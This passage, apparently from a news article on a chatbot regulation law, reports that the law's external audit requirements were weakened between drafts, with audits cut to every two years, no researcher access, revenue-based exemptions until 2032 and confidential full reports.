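Outside auditors are supposed to catch that, but the bill's audit requirements became weaker between July and September, even as its rules on personality grew more detailed. The July version required annual audits and a way for qualified researchers to study anonymised audit data. The final law requires an audit only every two years, gives researchers no such access, and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. For a chatbot already on the market, the first audit isn't due until January 2029. The public will get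 a high-level summary, but the full report stays confidential, even if the attorney general has cause to request it.
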